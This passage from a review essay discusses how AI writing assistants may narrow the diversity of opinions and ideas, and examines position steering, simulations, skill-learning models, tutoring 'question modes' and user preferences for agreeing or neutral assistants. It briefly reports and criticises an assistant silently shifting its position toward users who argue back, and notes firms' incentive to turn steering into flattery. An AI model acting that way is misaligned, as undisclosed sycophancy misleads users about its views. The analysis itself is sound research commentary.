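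This drift may weaken the effect of neutral and opposing answers on the diversity of opinion, because a user who argues back gets an assistant closer to her own view. But it is a poor substitute for deliberate steering. Users who accept the first reply still get the default, so the benefit depends on effort, which is the same inequality that Castro and colleagues describe. The assistant also changes its position without asking the user what she believes or telling her about the change.

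### Neutral, agreeing and opposing assistants compared

To measure how steering affects the diversity of views, researchers would need to give people with known opinions an assistant that is neutral, agrees with them or opposes them, then compare the spread of their opinions afterward. None of the human experiments described here does this. Huq and colleagues had no neutral assistant. Zhu and colleagues compared an opposing assistant with one that defended the user's view while the user argued against it, and Jiang and colleagues' chatbots all began by opposing the user.

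In a simulation, Grisold and Schneider (2026, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*) had language models play people with different backgrounds who rated 50 controversial statements on a five-point scale. One statement was that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, the simulated people read one another's ratings and reasons and, in most conditions, a reply from an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant to agree, disagree or be neutral, and gave it either no information about the user, a profile with details such as religion, or the user's own answer to the question.

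In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information about users changed the average rating by only 0.069 compared with discussions without AI. A disagreeing assistant changed it by 0.123 with no information and by 0.211 with the user's profile. Profiles also significantly strengthened the effect of agreeing assistants (p < 0.001). Assistants that had only the user's answer had much less effect than those with profiles. When they disagreed, they changed the rating by 0.098, less than disagreeing assistants with no information.

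These figures suggest a practical advantage to steering an assistant by the user's stated position. The assistant can follow what she said about rent control without knowing her age, religion or party, details that seem to make a model's arguments more persuasive. Earlier experiments with simulated writers also suggested that a person's background is a weak substitute for her own first idea when the aim is variety.

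Neutral assistants had a larger effect in groups of similar people, where they changed the average by 0.123 instead of 0.069 (p < 0.01). Grisold and Schneider believe that such groups reinforce their members' opinions and that a neutral assistant pulls members back toward the middle. They present this as a way to weaken echo chambers and suggest that regulators might require developers to instruct their assistants to be neutral. But if one group moves toward the middle from the left and another from the right, they become more alike. Whether this is moderation or homogenization depends on whether people changed their minds for good reasons, which average ratings can't show.

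The averages also don't show how the spread of views changed. An assistant that agrees with each user might push the two sides further apart while leaving the average unchanged. Simulated people are an uncertain guide to real ones, because language models give less varied answers than people do and may accept one another's arguments more readily. Grisold and Schneider rightly present their results as hypotheses to test.

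### When steering is worth its cost

The best argument for steering is that an unsteered assistant pulls people's texts toward one point, and according to Castro and colleagues, most users will reasonably decide that correcting it isn't worth the trouble. These users want to save time, not to express a more typical opinion. A steered assistant lets them finish a letter quickly and still say what they would have said with more time. It helps people most when their views are far from the default, because they would otherwise have to explain themselves at length. It also keeps a developer's bias out of what other people write under their own names.

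The best argument against steering is that differences between people are valuable partly because people can learn from them. If each resident of a city knows only the case for his own opinion, the city has diverse opinions, but its residents learn little from them. Many opinions are also less settled than the theory assumes. Someone who has barely thought about rent control may type that she is against it, receive three polished paragraphs supporting her view, and come away with a conviction she didn't have before. Zhu and colleagues' results make this worry more credible. Companies also have a reason to let steering become flattery, because users tend to like assistants that agree with them.

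These arguments apply to different uses of an assistant. When a user wants a text that will speak for her, such as a letter, a speech or a comment at a public meeting, the case for steering is stronger, because the main danger is that the text will express somebody else's view. When she asks a question to decide what she thinks, steering removes much of what she could have learned, so a neutral answer serves her better despite its effect on the diversity of opinion.

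Even a letter arguing for the user's position can take other views into account. Relational assistance, which kept to each user's position while taking account of what others in the group believed, led to more mixed groups. An assistant could do something similar by asking the user to state her position and reasons in her own words, drafting from those, and showing the best objection beside the draft. Researchers have tested parts of this separately, but not whether the combination keeps people's reasons as well as their conclusions diverse. If the user has no view yet, the assistant has nothing to steer toward, and guessing one from her profile would give her an opinion typical of people like her instead of her own.

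## Whether people choose these designs and keep using them

A design can preserve diversity only if people use it. Participants in an experiment use whatever the researchers give them, but in everyday use people can ignore a chatbot's question, switch off a mode or open a different chatbot. Uptake means whether people freely choose a design and keep using it.

Evidence about whether people use these designs varies in strength. Stated willingness is the weakest, because saying yes to a researcher doesn't commit anyone to using the design. What people do when they have a real choice is better evidence, and continued use of a real product is better still, since many people try a new feature only once. The table shows the evidence for each design from the studies described here.

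| Design | Stated willingness or ratings | Free choice | Continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming ideas first | Greater sense of ownership | Only indirect, from how people use ordinary chatbots | Not measured |
| Varied suggestions | Not measured | The developer chooses | Not measured |
| Map and slider | 11 of 16 people would use the less common text for most tasks | Not measured | Not measured |
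| Reward for originality | Not measured | Whoever pays for the work chooses | Not measured |
| Question mode | More ownership, more work | Students often avoid guidance | Some evidence from AI tutors |
| Position steering | Higher ratings for assistants that agree | People often sent steered messages, but had no neutral assistant to choose instead | Not measured |

Varied suggestions and rewards for originality have an advantage in adoption because users don't have to switch them on. Users could still leave for another assistant if they found varied suggestions less useful.

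### Who gains from a ready answer and who loses

A hypothetical example shows how strong the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described can be. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, each person who accepts the AI's idea saves work worth 10 points but lowers the value of the group's pool of ideas by 15 points, a loss that all 100 share equally. Each person who accepts gains 10 points and loses only 0.15 through her own choice. If everyone accepts, each person gains 10 points and loses 15, ending up 5 points worse off. Even a person who knows this does better by accepting, because refusing would mean giving up 10 points to save herself 0.15.

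People also copy one another's habits, so the way of using AI that benefits individuals most may spread. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models this process. It distinguishes complement use, in which a person takes suggestions from AI but produces most of the work, from substitute use, in which the AI produces most of it.

In the model, each person finds the most skilled person around, whose skill is *z*, and tries to learn from them. The learner's new skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the best of several attempts:

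new skill ~ Gumbel(*z* − *α*, *β*)

Here *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the person she copies, and *β* is how much learners' results vary. Variation matters because a few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied, and everyone then learns from them. Zhong and colleagues took this account of how skills accumulate from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. They also assumed that AI reduces both *α* and *β*, and that substitute use reduces both more than complement use does. In one of their comparisons, complement use cuts *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, while substitute use halves both.

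The next table shows how those cuts affect a group of 1,000 people who all use AI in the same way. The figures show skill relative to the person everyone copied, calculated from the formula with illustrative values of *α* = 4 and *β* = 1.

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| Complement | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Substitute | −1.7 | +1.7 |

Substitute use gives the average learner the best result but slows the group's progress the most. Each generation copies the best learner from the previous one, so a group of substitute users advances by 1.7 points per generation, compared with 3.9 for complement users.

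People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI. Person *i* meets person *k* at random and adopts *k*'s way with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*δ*(*z*ₖ − *z*ᵢ)))

where *δ* sets how strongly differences in skill matter. The probability is one half if the two are equally skilled and approaches 1 as *k* pulls ahead. In a population where anyone can learn from anyone, substitute use always took over, because its users were more skilled on average while still learning from discoveries that other people had made. In separate populations, substitute use led at first, but complement use overtook it after 18 generations.

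Complement use could survive if people learned mostly within their own group. Zhong and colleagues divided the 1,000 people in their model into three groups, one with no AI users at the start, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. Over 100 runs, complement use spread through the whole population only when more than about 90% of the copying of AI habits happened within groups. In one example it did so at 85%, but the printed settings for that example have the same cut in *α* for both uses, which contradicts the model's assumption and may be a misprint.

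The model shows that such a trap is possible, but the loss of variety is an assumption, not a finding. Zhong and colleagues say that neither their model nor Henrich's has strong empirical support, and that they left out the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning. The model also requires a ranking of skill that everyone recognizes. This is reasonable for engineering or music production, but not for opinions on topics like rent control, where there is no most skilled view for everyone to copy.

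In another model, from *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people who rely on AI lose practice, which makes AI still more attractive to them. But as AI-assisted work becomes more alike, competition for originality reduces the benefit of using AI, so some people return to working alone. One possible drawback of varied suggestions is that, in this model, more diverse AI output can make widespread adoption harder to reverse, presumably because it removes one of the reasons to stop using AI.

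### Designs that make people think first

Before chatbots were common, researchers had already found that people may not like the designs that help them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an AI's advice on a decision. For example, the advice might appear only after a delay or when the user presses a button. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than showing explanations of its advice did. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it.

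The designs also mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. If the same holds for producing ideas, an optional human-first workflow may appeal mostly to people who would have thought for themselves anyway. However, the experiment tested decisions in which the AI's advice could be wrong, so it can't show how people would treat a brainstorming tool.

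Later studies of chatbots suggest the same, but the evidence is weaker. In the experiment on car features, people found question mode more demanding than an ordinary chatbot. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) compared four assistants for students learning to program. Two gave direct help and two asked Socratic questions, and one of each kind had information about the problem the student was working on. Students whose Socratic assistant lacked this information sent an average of 11.1 messages per problem, compared with 4.1 to 5.1 in the other three groups. Much of the burden of being questioned may therefore come from having to explain the problem, which developers can avoid by giving the assistant that information.

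Even with that information, 7 of 30 students with a Socratic assistant (23%) said they had also used another language model, compared with 9–15% in the other groups. One of them called the assistant "super rigid". The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few students the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. Still, the result is a reason for tests of question mode to ask about the use of other chatbots.

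Conversation records show more avoidance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applied automated measures to 500 conversations between students and AI systems, including tools designed to guide students toward an answer. By its count, students ignored the guidance 49.0% of the time, reworded their request to get around it 20.8% of the time, and asked directly for the answer 18.3% of the time. When the tools were optional, students explored more in ordinary weeks and turned to getting answers when they had an assessment. So people may accept an AI's questions when they have time but reject them when they have a deadline, which is also when their work enters the shared pool of ideas.

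But people with an ordinary chatbot don't always use it to replace their own thinking. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) analyzed the logs of students who received ChatGPT accounts and found that 56% used it to explain concepts, 29% to draft responses, 23% to edit them and 16% to summarize readings. These categories overlap, and the percentages don't show how often each student did each thing. Still, more students sought explanations than drafts without being required to. Many writers in the essay experiment on money and happiness also didn't let the model write for them.

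### Question modes in real products

Several companies now offer the public a question mode, though they built it to help people learn rather than to preserve diversity of ideas. OpenAI has study mode in ChatGPT, Google has Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic has Learning Mode in Claude. The nonprofit Khan Academy has a tutoring chatbot called Khanmigo.

The clearest evidence on uptake comes from Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, and it is discouraging. Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, reports on a new study in which middle school students rarely used the tutor when it was optional. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, predicted a revolution in learning when he introduced it. Three years later, in an interview quoted in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he said, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event."

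The questions may not be the only reason, because students who don't want extra help with mathematics might ignore any tutor, even one that gives answers. The evidence doesn't include a comparison with such a tutor. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* describes changes to Khanmigo that address a different weakness. Khanmigo now receives information about which skills a student has mastered and can offer to review earlier ones. Khan Academy planned to bring the new version to all its partner school districts in summer 2026. It says some of the changes work well and others still need improvement.

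OpenAI's two 2026 reports on how students use ChatGPT don't give the number or share of users who turn on study mode. *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework in the United States at the busiest time of year, and up to 70 million conversations a week worldwide in which people test themselves. Of the self-testing conversations OpenAI analysed, 58% included the learner's own attempt. That percentage doesn't show how often students in general try a problem first, because it covers only conversations that involved self-testing. OpenAI acknowledges that its broader analysis of homework can't yet separate productive practice from looking for quick answers.

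OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Some were offered study mode, and the others used ordinary web search and YouTube. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance. Some students used study mode much more than others, even in sessions of nominally 40 minutes set aside for using it. Technical problems explain part of this variation in neuroscience. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether students would have chosen it over study mode.

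Google provides even less evidence. Its *Our Approach to AI in Learning* (2025) says that India has become the top country for Guided Learning, but this ranking doesn't show what share of Gemini's users choose the mode or return to it.

The number of people who switch a mode on would overstate how many answer its questions. *TeachLM* (2025) reports informal, manual tests of the products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. ChatGPT still gave answers away with little prompting, and all three products spent almost no time finding out what the learner already knew or wanted. The tests used 2025 versions, which the companies may have changed since. Failing to find out what learners know or want matters for diversity as well as for learning, because an assistant that doesn't know what a user already thinks is more likely to ask everyone the same questions.

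### Whether people prefer agreement or neutrality

One large experiment suggests that people would like position steering. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom chat with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The topics were quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, research on animals and limits on hate speech. The researchers randomly assigned each person an assistant that argued for or against the proposal.

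Eder and colleagues found that people rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The differences were modest, with a one-standard-deviation increase in agreement between person and assistant associated with an increase of roughly 0.16 to 0.22 standard deviations in ratings of satisfaction, competence and trust. They write that participants preferred to interact with models that shared their opinions, but each participant interacted with and rated only one assistant, so nobody chose between them.

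Participants rated the assistant that agreed with them as more persuasive, but their opinions changed more after they talked to the one that disagreed. Part of the change may be a statistical artefact. People's answers to the same questions vary a little each time, so someone with a strongly favourable score tends to score slightly lower the second time. If the assistant had argued against the proposal, that drop would look like persuasion. A group that answered twice without chatting would have shown how much of the change this explains.

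Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that American Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to AI answers without a political slant. Democrats rated left-leaning answers higher than other people did, and Republicans did the same for right-leaning ones. The study, by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

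Those ratings could be partly circular, since readers may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The researchers avoided some of this problem in a further test by instructing models to be neutral. People then saw less slant, especially Republicans, and reported greater satisfaction.

The two studies' findings about what people want are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because only one study tested neutral answers. Eder and colleagues found that people like an assistant that agrees with them more than one that opposes them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found the same preference between the two kinds of slanted answer, but people preferred neutral answers to both. Both findings would occur if people rank neutral answers first, agreeing ones second and opposing ones last.

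The setting may matter too. A reader who compares two written answers can easily notice that one leaves out half the debate. Someone in a conversation has no second answer to compare, and may enjoy it when the AI keeps agreeing with her. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall suggests that people want neutrality when they think about it but like agreement in the moment. He may be right, but the studies also differed in country, topics and models, so comparing them can't test his explanation.

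Neither study tested the kind of steered answer described in the last section. The slanted answers that Americans read leaned toward a party, not toward what a particular reader had said. The British participants were discussing a question, not asking for help with a letter, and preferences may differ between those two uses. To find out what people would keep using, researchers could give the same people a neutral assistant and a steered one for several weeks and let them choose which to use for each task.

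### Defaults, optional modes and rules

The people who use an optional mode are mostly those who already want it, as Khanmigo's low use illustrates. If the mode is the default, everyone who doesn't change the setting uses it. In Castro and colleagues' theory, that is most people, because changing a default takes effort.

The evidence that defaults raise the use of question-first designs is suggestive at best. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant for computer science students with general, homework and practice modes. Students could pick a mode, but if the software detected a homework question in another mode, it prompted them to switch to homework mode, which is meant to stop them from getting direct answers. Homework mode accounted for 53.79% of conversations. Practice mode had no such detection, and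 students used it least. The prompt probably increased the use of homework mode, but students also have to hand in homework, while practice is optional. A developer could measure the prompt's effect by turning the detection on for a random half of students.

A teacher's involvement seems to make a larger difference. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that 69% of students met or exceeded the usage target in an eight-week trial in which teachers used Guided Learning in mathematics classes. The company puts the usual figure for voluntary educational technology at 5%. The two figures come from different products and different targets, so the gap doesn't measure what the teachers added. Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's product. Even so, the contrast with Khanmigo's low use as an optional tutor suggests that teachers' involvement matters.

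Schools also decide which assistant students use. In the experiment with ChatGPT accounts, access raised students' use of ChatGPT by 60.2 percentage points and their use of other AI models by 2.9 points, a change that was not statistically significant. A school that buys everyone the same assistant may therefore lead its students to draw more of their ideas from one source.

Some teachers already have a human-first rule. Casey Cuny, an English teacher in California whose work OpenAI describes in its August report, summarizes his as "humans draft; AI feedback, humans finish". In one of his exercises, students pick a subject they care about, such as a football team or a Radiohead album. ChatGPT supplies a claim and evidence, and the student develops the argument. After two weeks, his students scored 23% above the school average on a writing assessment, though OpenAI notes that this doesn't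 prove that AI caused the result. The essays should differ because students choose different subjects, but ChatGPT still supplies the claims, so the rule preserves students' drafting more than their ideas.

Rules are easiest to enforce in a supervised lesson. At home, a student can ask another chatbot, as some of the programming students did. Rewarding original work gives people less reason to evade the rules, and it worked in the experiment on camera pitches.

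Institutions also have a motive that individual users lack. A company that asks 100 employees for product ideas and develops the best one loses directly if all 100 propose the same thing. In terms of the earlier example, the company loses the full 15 points, not 0.15, each time someone accepts the common idea, so it has good reason to pay for effort that no employee would make unrewarded. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* recommends that organizations reserve the first ideas for people, let them work in their own languages, and reward originality over speed. Many non-native speakers in the paper's experiment freely chose to use their own language, so at least that measure would get some uptake without being compulsory.

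Dong and Yakura also cite research in which groups solved problems better when their members were only partly connected, because they didn't all settle on the same solution too early. They compare relying on one family of models to everyone listening to the same very persuasive neighbour. Zhong and colleagues likewise recommend that organizations keep some separation from one another and use models trained on different data. These proposals come from theory and short experiments, and neither team tested them in a working organization.

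There is usually no such institution for political opinions. A teacher can ask students to write down a position and their reasons before they open a chatbot, but nobody can require this of a citizen who wants help with a letter, and few people would want anyone to have that power. The developer's default therefore matters a lot. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid consultant to Meta, proposes that an assistant answer neutrally first and then offer a menu of openly labeled viewpoints, instead of quietly adapting to what it has inferred about the user. Guidance from the Trump administration allows this, since it tells developers not to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

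Hall built a prototype and sketched three versions of the menu: an invitation below the neutral answer, answers from different viewpoints side by side, and a viewpoint the user picks in advance. He says it is unclear how often people would accept the invitation. Like other forms of position steering, the menu would need a place for users to enter their own reasons.
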